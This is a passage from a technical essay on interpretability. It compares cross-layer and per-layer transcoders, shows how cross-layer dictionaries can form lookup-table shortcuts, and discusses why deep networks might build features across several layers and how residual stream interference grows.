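The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed the network perfectly. The second-layer PLT read $e$ to $h$, as the network does. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used no second-layer latents, and eight first-layer latents formed a lookup table instead. Four each activated on one of the inputs with a true answer and wrote the outputs of both layers, while the other four handled the false cases. In the CLT's graph, the inputs therefore connect directly to $i$, and $e$ to $h$ are by-products that no latent reads.

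A simplified version shows why the loss favours this. The researchers' CLT used somewhat different latents because they standardised the activations before training. The table compares three exact solutions. A lookup table here has one latent for each of the 12 inputs on which the first layer writes anything. The penalty is for an input whose answer is true, with $c = \lambda = 1$.

| Solution | Latents in dictionary | Active latents, true answer | Penalty, true answer | Average active latents, all inputs |
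|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each of $e, f, g, h$ and $i$ | 5 | 3 | 2.28 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table in the first layer, one latent for $i$ in the second | 13 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table that also writes $i$ | 12 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

In the first row, three latents each write a vector of length 1, and each has a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. In the last row, a single latent writes three numbers of size 1, so its joined decoder length is $\sqrt3$ and its penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt3) \approx 0.94$. All three solutions have zero error, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and only a CLT can use the solution with the lowest penalty.

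We can expose the shortcut by canceling $e$ and $g$ before the second layer reads them. The network's $i$ then falls from 1 to 0, but the CLT still predicts 1 because its latents have already read the inputs. Unusual inputs can also reveal the difference. For $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=0.5$, $d=-1$, the network gives $i=0.5$, while a lookup latent that adds up $a-b+c-d$ gives about 0.88 or 0, depending on its threshold.

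One proposed remedy is to add the decoder lengths of different layers, as crosscoders do, instead of joining the directions. In this example, that would raise the penalty on the shortcut only from 0.94 to 0.98, because the tanh has nearly levelled off. This may be why someone who tried the change on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active latents were distributed over layers. Letting each latent write only to the next few layers, another proposal, would rule out long shortcuts but still allow the one in this example, which spans two layers.

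The counterexample is limited because lookup tables grow quickly. With 20 pairs of inputs instead of two, a lookup table would need $2^{20}$ latents, about a million, for the true answers alone, while the network's own method would need 41. A CLT has too few latents to do this for every computation in a language model, but it can do it for combinations that occur often in its training data, such as a standard legal text.

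### Signs of shortcuts in language models

The toy-network researchers found such a case in the MIT licence, a software licence that appears in many files. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, latents for "sell" combine with latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another present-tense verb. When the researchers suppressed the verb-list latents, the model predicted "selling" instead.

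The verb-list latents aren't specific to the licence. They were active as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them had a similar effect in an invented licence. The CLT graph contained no counterpart to these latents and connected the prediction mainly to latents in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation. The steering results favour the PLT's account, although the PLT may also have introduced steps that the model doesn't perform.

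Looking for a general tendency, the same team found that the first layer of CLTs for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, but in PLT graphs it was spread fairly evenly across layers. The two Gemma dictionaries came from different developers, so differences in training other than the CLT or PLT design may also have affected this result.

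A faithful CLT might also produce an excess of early latents. If the model computes a feature early and later layers amplify it, a CLT is supposed to represent it once, near the start. The excess therefore shows where to look for shortcuts, but not how many there are.

The results from cross-layer tools also depend on the model and the training method. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with exactly 360 active latents per token. One version used ten latents from each layer, and the other selected the strongest latents across all layers. The second version gave 12 to 14 latents to most of layers 10 to 22, whose outputs are the hardest to reconstruct, and on average only 0.90 to the last layer.

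Between layers 5 and 27, this allocation closely followed how badly the fixed version reconstructed each layer, with a correlation of 0.85. Some early layers got more latents than their reconstruction difficulty would suggest, such as layer 3, which got 13.8. Zhuo and colleagues link this to how easily latents can write to later layers, but the shared budget was not concentrated in the first few layers.

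Flexible allocation reduced unexplained variance only from 27.64 to 27.07 percent and made reconstruction worse in the last nine layers, but it raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. These improvements are useful, but neither measure can detect a shortcut. The CLT for the Boolean network makes no errors, so its completeness and replacement scores would both be perfect despite its shortcut.

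### Latents that match single neurons

We can also check whether a dictionary reflects the model's computation by comparing it with the model's weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looks for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both match those of a single MLP neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. The study extends the concern about CLTs, although Piotrowski works at Anthropic.

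In 13 per-layer transcoders, latents that matched neurons typically accounted for about half of all latent activations in late layers. They were also more stable across random starts. When the researchers trained the same transcoder twice, most latents that appeared in both runs matched neurons.

They then compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original MLP, which describe how each one's output responds to tiny changes in the input. In Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The matched latents alone reached the same value, while the unmatched ones reached only about 0.05. So the unmatched latents improve the reconstruction but do little to reproduce the MLP's local responses.

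For CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of a latent's output goes to later layers. For a latent read at layer $k$, this share is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell>k} \lVert d^{\,k\to\ell}\rVert^2}{\sum_{\ell\ge k} \lVert d^{\,k\to\ell}\rVert^2} .$$

In cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents that didn't match a neuron generally had a share above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group that did match neurons, judged only by encoder directions, had a share of around 0.5. Latents that matched their closest neuron better tended to have a lower share in every layer examined, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. The researchers tentatively conclude that the connections to later layers aren't faithful to the model.

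I think this conclusion is too strong for the evidence. If neurons in several layers build a feature jointly, a latent for that feature should match no single neuron and write to several layers. So the negative correlation would fit either a real cross-layer feature or an artefact of training. The Jacobian results can't be used to tell which it is, because they come from per-layer transcoders.

A share above 0.8 also needs to be compared with a baseline. At layer 18 of the Gemma CLT, a latent can write to eight layers, so if all its decoder directions have the same length, its share is $7/8 \approx 0.88$. As with the norm coherence of crosscoders, a high share may just be left over from random initialization. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in one type of per-layer transcoder, unmatched latents often stayed close to their initialization. It is unclear whether this also happened in the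 two CLTs.

The matched latents may be more revealing. A neuron writes only to its own layer, yet about half of the squared decoder length of these latents is in later layers. That half must represent what later MLPs do when the neuron is active. Those MLPs may be responding to the neuron or to something else that tends to occur at the same time, and we can't tell which from the decoder. If they respond to the neuron, the CLT represents an indirect effect as a direct one.

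### Similar accuracy in a vision model

If direct links to later layers captured important computation that PLTs miss, a model might perform better with CLTs in place of its MLPs than with PLTs. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues tested this in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its 12-layer vision transformer has one token for each patch of the image and a summary token for the whole image. The table shows classification accuracy in percent after replacing the MLPs in all layers for all tokens.

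| Images | Original model | With PLTs | With CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 53.89 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

The CLT was slightly worse on all three, but slightly better when the researchers replaced only the last five layers. For the summary token alone, both versions stayed within half a point of the original. Links across layers therefore made little difference to accuracy in this model.

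The CLT reconstructed each MLP output at a patch token mostly from latents in the same layer, but for the summary token it drew on latents from many layers. This is evidence against the idea that a CLT always moves its work into the earliest layers. It doesn't show that the model itself assembles the summary token this way.

Chatzoudis and colleagues tested these contributions by removing some of them from the CLT's reconstruction of the last MLP. Removing the largest one lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.54 to 74.94 percent, while keeping only the four largest gave 80.56 percent. The test shows which parts of the reconstruction matter, but the Boolean CLT would pass it too. Removing the first layer's contribution to $i$ would destroy the answer, even though the network computes $i$ in the second layer.

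### Checks for a claimed cross-layer feature

A latent that writes to several layers is a reason to look for a cross-layer feature in the model. Suppose a CLT has a latent at layer 8 that also writes to layer 12. These checks would help to establish what it represents:

1. Use the test for amplification: cancel what layers 8 to 11 add in response to the feature, before layer 12 reads it. If layer 12 then stops writing its part, the direct link in the graph is a shortcut.
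2. If layer 12 does depend on an earlier result, check whether that result is the same feature by comparing when the two are active. In the Boolean network, $e$ is active on four inputs and $i$ on only two of those, so $e$ is a separate step and not an early version of $i$.
3. Train PLTs on the same data with the same sparsity. If they have a latent between the two layers that the CLT lacks, test it on unrelated texts, as in the licence example. If it is active there and steering it has the expected effect, the CLT has probably skipped a step.
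4. Test predictions that the graph doesn't confirm automatically. These include effects at least two steps after the intervention, and rare combinations of familiar inputs, for which a lookup table is unlikely to have an entry.
5. Compare the latent's decoder lengths with those at the start of training, and train the CLT again from another random start. A latent that doesn't reappear may still describe something real, but its links to later layers need stronger support from interventions.

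## Why might a deep network build one feature in several layers?

Deep networks may build some features in several layers, even though a direct link in a CLT graph can be an artefact. A network may have more layers than a computation needs, a single layer may have too few neurons to do the computation, or training may push neighbouring layers towards the same task.

### Layers that work almost in parallel

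Suppose two successive layers add $f_1$ and $f_2$ to a stream $x$. After both layers, the stream is

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x+f_1(x)\big) = x + f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \Big[f_2\big(x+f_1(x)\big) - f_2(x)\Big].$$

The bracket is the interaction term from the test in *Functional Depth Is Learned*. If it is zero, the two layers could be replaced by one wider layer containing all their heads and neurons. For small $f_1$, the bracket is approximately $J_2(x)\,f_1(x)$, where $J_2$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f_2$. It is zero if layer 2 doesn't respond to the directions that layer 1 writes, and tiny if both layers change the residual stream only a little.

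Small interactions between layers can add up, though. Suppose each of 100 layers strengthens a feature by 1 percent of its current value. Two layers multiply the feature by 1.0201, compared with 1.02 if they worked in parallel, but all 100 multiply it by 2.70, compared with 2 in parallel. Neighbouring layers can therefore work almost in parallel even if the network as a whole does not.

Spare layers might lead to the split circuits that Lindsey and colleagues describe because there are many more ways to spread a circuit across layers than to fit it in one. Suppose six neurons together recognise France from clues that are in the stream by layer 7, and nothing uses the result before layer 18. Each neuron can be in any of the ten layers in between. Of the million possible arrangements, only ten put all six neurons in the same layer. If training were equally likely to produce any of these arrangements,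 it would almost always spread the feature across several layers.

But training may well produce some arrangements more often than others. In Muşat's 12-layer models, for example, most heads stayed idle rather than each doing part of the computation. A feature that needs only one neuron also can't be split across layers. If spare depth is the explanation, the parts of a feature should lie between the layer where its clues appear and the layer that first uses it, and they should be closer together in shallower models.

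### Too few neurons in one layer

Limited width could force a network to spread a computation. For example, a network might have to compute the AND of every pair of 100 true-or-false inputs, only a few of which are true at once. There are 4,950 pairs, but 100 neurons can be enough to estimate all of them.

In a simplified version of this idea, each neuron reads a random 30 or so of the inputs and computes

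$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in S_n} x_i - 1\Big),$$

where $S_n$ is the set of inputs that neuron $n$ reads. The neuron stays at zero unless at least two of its inputs are true. About nine neurons read any given pair $i$ and $j$, and the average of those nine is the estimate of "$i$ and $j$". If only $i$ and $j$ are true, the average is 1. If only $i$ is true, it is 0. If $i$ and some third input $k$ are true, about three of the nine neurons also read $k$, so the estimate is about 0.3 when it should be 0.

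The estimates are noisy at this size. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, in a related construction with random weights, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of neurons.

The 100 neurons can be spread across several layers. Suppose the inputs occupy one part of the residual stream, the outputs occupy a perpendicular part, and every neuron reads only from the first and writes only to the second. Each neuron can then go in any of ten layers, chosen at random. No neuron reads what another has written, so the interaction term is exactly zero, and the ten layers together compute what one layer of 100 neurons would.

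In this network, no single layer computes any AND reliably. The nine neurons for a given pair are almost certainly spread over several layers, so after layer 5 the estimate has reached only about half its final value. An SAE trained on the residual stream at that point would be trained on thousands of half-computed features. Each neuron also contributes to about 435 ANDs, one for each pair it reads, so the network is a clear example of cross-layer superposition.

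Computing each AND with neurons from several layers also makes it more likely that at least one neuron reads both inputs. Suppose instead that each layer computed a tenth of the ANDs alone, with its own ten neurons. If each neuron still read 30 percent of the relevant inputs, about 39 percent of pairs would have no neuron that read both inputs, and the layer couldn't estimate those ANDs. With all 100 neurons available to every pair, this happens to only about one pair in 12,000. Each neuron in a layer could read more inputs to cover more pairs, but that would increase the interference.

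Someone proposed this construction in an online discussion, in reply to the objection that superposition is a property of the activation space and not of the neurons in a layer. The objection is correct about the finished features. At the end of the network, 4,950 features share at most 100 dimensions of one vector, which is ordinary superposition, and you can't tell from that vector which layers wrote what. But the network computes those features differently from a network with one large layer. Before the last layer has run, the value of an AND can only be found by combining neurons from all ten layers. The proposer would be most convinced by a real network with a circuit whose operations cannot be localised to any single MLP.

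A shortage of heads might also lead a model to combine heads from different layers. Two layers of 12 heads contain 24 single heads and 132 pairs within a layer. If every skip-trigram needed its own head or pair, the model could implement at most 156 without pairing heads across layers. Any more would need some of the 144 cross-layer pairs. But Anthropic's two-head copying scheme has no such limit, so a large number of skip-trigrams doesn't show that heads are scarce.

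### A trained example, but not a language model

I know of no published model that fully meets Anthropic's January 2024 request for a toy language model with cross-layer superposition.

The closest example is a small network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, so that only a few components matter for any one input. The small network has a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions and two MLPs with 25 neurons each, and it learns to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. After training, the network uses neurons in both MLPs for single inputs, and APD finds components that span both layers and mostly correspond to single inputs.

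The decomposition is less clean than when all 50 neurons are in one layer, since more components handle two inputs instead of one. One possible reason is that APD measures a component's simplicity by the rank of its weight matrices, so a computation can look more complex when it spans two layers rather than one.

It's also unclear whether such networks really compute more functions than they have neurons. Shi and colleagues review later experiments on the one-layer version, whose fixed embedding gives the inputs slightly overlapping directions. The task therefore includes some linear mixing of the inputs as well as the ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues (2026) removed this mixing, the network no longer did better than a simple strategy that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Each experiment was run only once, and the exact mechanism is still unknown.

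The choice of loss also matters. In a one-layer network without the mixing, squared error again produced a network that handled half the inputs and dropped the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that raising errors to the fourth power instead led each input to use 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron to handle 10 to 12 inputs. If those neurons were split evenly between two layers and each feature's neurons were assigned at random, a six-neuron feature would fall within one layer only about 2 percent of the time. A loss that penalizes large errors heavily might therefore produce a clearer example of cross-layer superposition, though testing this in a language model would require a separate experiment.

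### Training in very deep networks

Some theorems describe what happens to training as a residual network gets deeper. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, studied networks with $L$ layers of $M$ units each, where a unit can be a neuron or an attention head. Layer $\ell$ computes

$$h^\ell = h^{\ell-1} + \frac{1}{LM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi\big(h^{\ell-1}, z^{j,\ell}\big),$$

where $z^{j,\ell}$ holds the weights of unit $j$ and $\phi$ is what the unit writes. All units start with independent random weights. As $L$ grows, the trained network approaches a limit in which the stream changes continuously with relative depth $s = \ell/L$:

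$$\frac{dh}{ds} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(h, Z_s)\big].$$

Here $Z_s$ is a random unit at that depth, so the stream follows the average of infinitely many units. This limit doesn't require wide layers. For a fixed stream width and a fixed number of training steps, the difference between the network's output and the limit is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}} .$$

The first term is the error from taking discrete steps. The second is the sampling error from having only $LM$ units. It doesn't depend on how they are divided among layers, so a network with 100 layers of 10 units has the same sampling term as one with 10 layers of 100. Chizat confirmed the bound in small experiments, including some with one unit per layer. After 100 training steps, the errors were close to $0.15/L + 0.22/\sqrt{LM}$. For 100 layers, this formula gives 0.024 with one unit per layer and 0.004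 with 100 units per layer.

Neighbouring layers receive almost the same residual stream during the forward pass and almost the same gradient during the backward pass. Units in layers 40 and 41, for example, therefore train much as they would in the same layer.

Although the theorem isn't about interpretable features, it implies that a feature of fixed strength needs a number of layers proportional to the depth $L$, because each layer's whole update has a size of order $1/L$. A feature that takes 3 layers to build in a 30-layer network should take about 10 in a comparable 100-layer network, a proportion that spare depth alone doesn't predict.

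The result may not apply well to trained language models. It covers a bounded number of training steps, and the factor $1/(LM)$ already prevents one neuron from writing a whole feature in a very deep network. But the transcoder latents that Shabalin and Piotrowski matched to single neurons suggest that some neurons do write whole features in trained models. Many models also don't scale down their layers' outputs this way, although Chizat cites experiments in which transformers with a similar scaling did very well at language modelling.

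For blocks with an ordinary two-layer MLP, the sampling term also depends on the stream's width $D$ and becomes $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$. If $M$ is about equal to $D$, the term is about $1/\sqrt L$, or 0.1 for 100 layers, times an unknown constant. In *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) extend the limit to networks whose stream also grows wider, which adds an error of order $1/\sqrt D$. They write that their analysis formally applies to transformers whose heads have bounded query and key dimensions.

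### Averaging and iterative refinement

Layers may also share a feature because each one estimates it imperfectly. If $\ell$ layers each contribute $1/\ell$ of the answer with independent errors, the errors partly cancel and the total error shrinks like $1/\sqrt\ell$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss shrinks like $1/\ell$.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted about 200 results from language models that differed in width, depth and amount of training data. The part of the loss due to limited depth fell with depth $\ell$ roughly as $\ell^{-1.2}$, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent.

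Liu and colleagues compared this with small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-layer network. When all 128 layers had the same weights, the larger network's residual stream changed smoothly, and the loss of the fully trained small networks fell in inverse proportion to the cube of their depth. Giving each of the 128 layers independent weights made the stream change irregularly, and the loss then fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth. The language models look more like this second case, in which layers average instead of following a smooth path in small steps. However, the small networks had no attention, and Liu and colleagues can't rule out that another mechanism produces the same exponent.

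They also measured the angle by which each layer of Pythia-410M rotates the residual stream. For 99.6 percent of tokens, most middle layers rotated it by similar small angles. The other tokens mostly seemed to be the first tokens of documents, whose residual streams stop changing early. In deeper models, the average rotation per middle layer was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. The updates from neighbouring layers were nearly perpendicular to each other.

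These measurements fit averaging, but they describe whole update vectors, not single features. The updates would also be small, even and nearly perpendicular if each layer wrote a few features completely and left the rest to other layers. If neighbouring layers do share a signal, it must be a small part of their updates. When two updates have a shared part of length $a$ and independent parts of length $b$, the cosine between them is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$, so a cosine of 0.1 means the shared part accounts for only a tenth of the squared length.

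A related idea is iterative refinement, according to which each layer moves the stream a little further in a direction that reduces the loss. Unlike layers working in parallel, a refining layer responds to what is still missing. If France should reach a strength of 1 and each layer adds 30 percent of the remaining gap, three layers add 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15. The test for amplification can also identify refinement, even if all three cases start with the same recorded contributions:

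| What layers 9 and 10 do | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layers 9 and 10 after cancelling layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in parallel with layer 8 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Refine by closing part of the gap | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Amplify what layer 8 wrote | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 |

Refining layers do more when an earlier layer does less, which could partly explain the hydra effect.

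### What weight decay and gradient descent favour

Weight decay could also favour some ways of sharing a feature between layers over others. The following calculation is my own and not a published result.

Suppose neurons in $k$ layers already activate on texts about France, and training only sets how strongly each one writes the France direction. Their write weights must satisfy $w_1 + \dots + w_k = 1$. Weight decay favours an equal split, because the penalty $\sum_i w_i^2$ is smallest, at $1/k$, when every weight is $1/k$. Similarly, splitting a matrix $W$ into $k$ equal parts reduces the total penalty from $\lVert W\rVert^2$ to $k\,\lVert W/k\rVert^2 = \lVert W\rVert^2/k$.

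That changes if each layer needs a new neuron to detect France first. A neuron with read weight $r_i$ and write weight $w_i$ contributes $c_i = r_i w_i$. Because $(r_i - w_i)^2$ can't be negative,

$$r_i^2 + w_i^2 \ge 2\,r_i w_i = 2c_i ,$$

with equality when the two weights are the same. The lowest total penalty is $2\sum_i c_i$. This is 2 for a feature of strength 1, however many layers share it, so weight decay is indifferent.

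As within one layer, each attention head that repeats a pattern adds its own penalty $q$, so $k$ heads have a total penalty of $2 + kq$. For $q = 4$, the three cases compare as follows:

| What each layer needs | Penalty with one layer | Penalty with ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Only a write weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| A read weight and a write weight | 2 | 2 |
| A head with its own attention pattern | 6 | 42 |

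Weight decay should therefore spread the outputs of neurons that are active anyway, but discourage repeating the same attention in several layers. The network for pairwise ANDs is close to the first case, because every neuron in it is already needed for hundreds of other pairs.

Normalisation complicates the second case. Each block divides the stream by its length $s_i$ before reading it, so a neuron contributes $r_i w_i / s_i$ and the lowest penalty becomes $2 c_i s_i$. If the stream is twice as long at layer 20 as at layer 8, the same contribution has twice the penalty at layer 20. Weight decay then favours the earliest layer where the clues are available.

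When weight decay doesn't favor any particular split between layers, the starting weights can determine the split. Suppose two neurons in different layers receive the same training signal $g$, and neuron $i$'s read and write weights both equal $a_i$. Gradient descent in small steps changes each weight at the rate $g\,a_i$, so both neurons' weights grow by the same factor. If the weights start at 0.1 and 0.2, the neurons' contributions, which are proportional to $a_i^2$, stay in the ratio 1:4, and the finished feature is 20 percent from one layer and 80 percent from the other. Chance differences in starting weights can therefore concentrate a feature in one layer without any benefit to the network.

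This argument simplifies real training. Many optimisers shrink the weights in a separate step, which isn't exactly the same as adding a squared penalty to the loss. A small improvement in prediction can also outweigh a small difference in penalty.

### Removing and swapping layers

If neighbouring layers work in parallel, their order should hardly matter. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They removed one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, then compared the changed model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens. The changed models retained 72 to 95 percent of the original accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust.

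The first layer was an exception, since removing or swapping it ruined the predictions. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers also ruined them. In an earlier test that removed one layer at a time, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial.

For the middle layers, swapping did less damage than removing. This fits near-parallel layers, because swapping keeps both contributions while removal loses one. The difference between the two orders is

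$$\Big[f_2\big(x+f_1(x)\big) - f_2(x)\Big] - \Big[f_1\big(x+f_2(x)\big) - f_1(x)\Big],$$

which is zero if neither layer depends on the other.

But the difference can also be zero for layers that depend on each other. If one layer strengthens France by 10 percent and the next by 20 percent, its strength is multiplied by 1.32 in either order. Two layers that work on unrelated features can also swap places without harm. Robustness to swapping therefore shows that the order matters little, but it doesn't show that the layers build anything together. Lad and colleagues add that GPT-2 may be more robust than Pythia partly because of dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network during training.

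They propose that language models process text in four overlapping stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. **Feature engineering.** Layers up to about the middle build features from the context, while the model's provisional prediction hardly gets closer to the final one.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle, many neurons jointly turn features into predictions. Neurons that promote particular tokens are most common about 85 percent of the way through.
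4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens become more common than neurons that promote them.

We would most expect layers to share a feature in the third stage. Lad and colleagues tested this idea in GPT-2 XL by training linear classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers trained on a group of neurons did better than those trained on a single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself, so the information is spread over many neurons. But the result doesn't show that those neurons jointly write a feature for "ing", because a classifier can combine evidence that the model doesn't.

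### How current models use their depth

To test how much layers depend on one another, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, removed single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on maths problems and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Removing a layer from the first half often changed them a lot. Removing one from the second half had much less effect on other layers and very little on later tokens, although it affected the model's prediction about as much.

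The second half also tended to strengthen directions that were already in the stream, whereas much of the first half tended to weaken them. Together, these results suggest that many late layers contribute to the same prediction without depending on one another's output, as in parallel building. But removing one layer is a weak test of this, because a layer that amplifies the feature might also change very little. If ten earlier layers have each added a tenth of the feature, removing one of them would reduce the amplifying layer's output by only about 10 percent. To distinguish parallel building from amplification, a researcher would have to cancel the whole feature before it reaches a late layer.

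Csordás and colleagues also found specific pairs of layers in which the later one directly uses what the earlier one wrote, often with many layers in between. These may include induction heads, whose two steps can't run in parallel. So even if most layers work nearly in parallel on average, important circuits can depend on the order of the layers.

To find out what extra layers do, researchers trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a layer halfway through the small model corresponded to one about halfway through the large model, as if the large model had spread the same computation over more layers.

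The large-depth limit predicts this match between relative depths if each feature takes up a fixed proportion of the network. But a model with twice as many layers could produce the same match in two ways. Each layer could write half of every feature that a layer of the smaller model writes, or it could write half as many features, each in full. Only in the first case do several layers build a feature together.

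Models didn't seem to use more layers for harder problems. Layers mattered up to about the same depth for easy and difficult maths problems, and for questions with few or many reasoning steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise reports that models underuse their depth across different sizes, training methods and tasks. It studied Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions and to reason at length. It also notes that better measures of effective depth are still needed.

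Layers might also form groups, with averaging within each group and later groups depending on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which made the model fail to predict "Seattle", and then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring a state helped in two groups of layers. The earlier group seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later one seems to extract the city. A deeper model could have more layers in each group without having more groups. This would explain how a model can tolerate the removal of a layer and still have circuits that require several steps in order.

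The training task may also affect how a model uses its layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was stronger in models that reuse the same weights at several depths, especially when the models had to predict only the answers and not the questions. A Llama model the researchers fine-tuned on such problems mostly didn't show this pattern, so a model may keep using its layers the way it learned to in its original training.

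## What keeps a feature readable as later layers write over it?

Once a block has written the France vector into the residual stream, the residual connections copy it exactly to every later layer. But each later layer receives the normalised sum of that vector and everything else in the stream. As more layers write, the France vector makes up a smaller share of the total and other vectors overlap with its direction, so the feature can be hard to read at layer 20 even though it is still fully present there.

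### Dilution in a growing stream

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the length of the residual stream in a range of language models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, it grew by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, almost fivefold in total. A France vector that stayed the same over those layers would end up about a fifth as large relative to the stream.

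Some growth is expected. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers layers that each add an independent vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up, so the stream has length $\sqrt L$ after $L$ layers, and the next layer has to write a vector of about that length to have a comparable influence. This would give less than threefold growth between layers 5 and 41, so the later layers of GPT2-XL must write larger vectors. Heimersheim and Turner found that the OV matrices of the model's heads grow at about the same rate as the attention output.

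Their favoured explanation is that normalisation makes it hard to cancel a feature but easy to drown it out with larger ones. Suppose France has strength 2 in a stream of length 20 on one token, and strength 4 in a stream of length 40 on another. After normalisation, the two inputs can be identical, in which case a layer writes the same vector for both. If it writes −3 along the France direction, France ends up at −1 on the first token and 1 on the second. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same general point that a layer can match the length of the stream only on average, so it writes too much on some tokens and too little on others. Writing larger new features doesn't require such precision.

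In some models from EleutherAI, the group that developed Pythia, however, the stream got shorter at some layers, perhaps because those models can predict its length well enough to cancel features.

Researchers also disagree about whether the growth is a defect. Some architectures counteract it, for example by dividing each layer's normalised input by roughly the square root of the layer number. *LayerRoPE* (2026) argues that the growth encodes how deep a layer is. Across 16 language models, it finds that the normalisation's learned scaling weights change systematically with depth, and that about 99 percent of dimensions follow a shared trajectory. This pattern alone doesn't show that the layers use depth as a signal.

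Dilution by itself loses no information. Normalisation shrinks the France feature and everything else by the same factor, so a later layer could recover the original readout with read weights five times as large. But those weights would also magnify anything else that overlaps with the France direction.

### How large is the interference?

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a dot product of typical size $1/\sqrt d$. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with France have random signs and add up to an error of about

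$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

With GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and 50 other active features, the error is about 0.26. If later layers raise the number of active features to 200, the error grows to 0.51, even though no layer has changed the France vector.

The same estimate connects interference to dilution. If the rest of the stream has length $N$ and points in a random direction, its overlap with France is about $N/\sqrt d$. Here are the numbers for a France feature of strength 2 in a stream that grows from length 20 to length 80:

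| | Layer 8 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of France | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the stream | 20 | 80 |
| Typical interference for $d = 768$ | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Strength divided by interference | 2.8 | 0.7 |

By layer 20, the interference is typically larger than the feature. It is smaller than this estimate if most of the residual stream's length lies in a few directions that the read weights can avoid, and larger if related features, such as France and Belgium, have directions that overlap more than random ones do.

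A cleverer arrangement of the directions would help little. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a known lower bound on the overlap. Take $F$ features in $d$ dimensions, and any linear readout that returns 1 for a feature of strength 1. The average squared overlap with the other features is then at least

$$\frac{F-d}{d\,(F-1)} .$$

For three unit-length feature directions in a plane, the average squared dot product between pairs is at least 1/4. Directions 120 degrees apart reach this bound exactly, since each pair has a dot product of −0.5. For 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, the bound corresponds to a root-mean-square dot product of 0.0355, and random directions come close to it, at 0.0361.

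Directions from trained networks overlap slightly more than random ones. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released weight matrices, including 24 SAE decoders. Even with the best linear readout, the average squared overlap was 0.5 to 20 percent above the bound, while random directions came within 0.05 percent of it. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model also came close to the bound, so the excess seems to come from what the models learned rather than from SAE training.

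Interference also affects the connections between layers. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that if two layers both store features in superposition, the weights between them connect unrelated features. For example, a neuron that reads a DNA feature may also have a small weight on a France feature. When they trained the same toy model twice, the useful connections were similar in both runs, but the unwanted ones differed.

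### Layers that erase or strengthen

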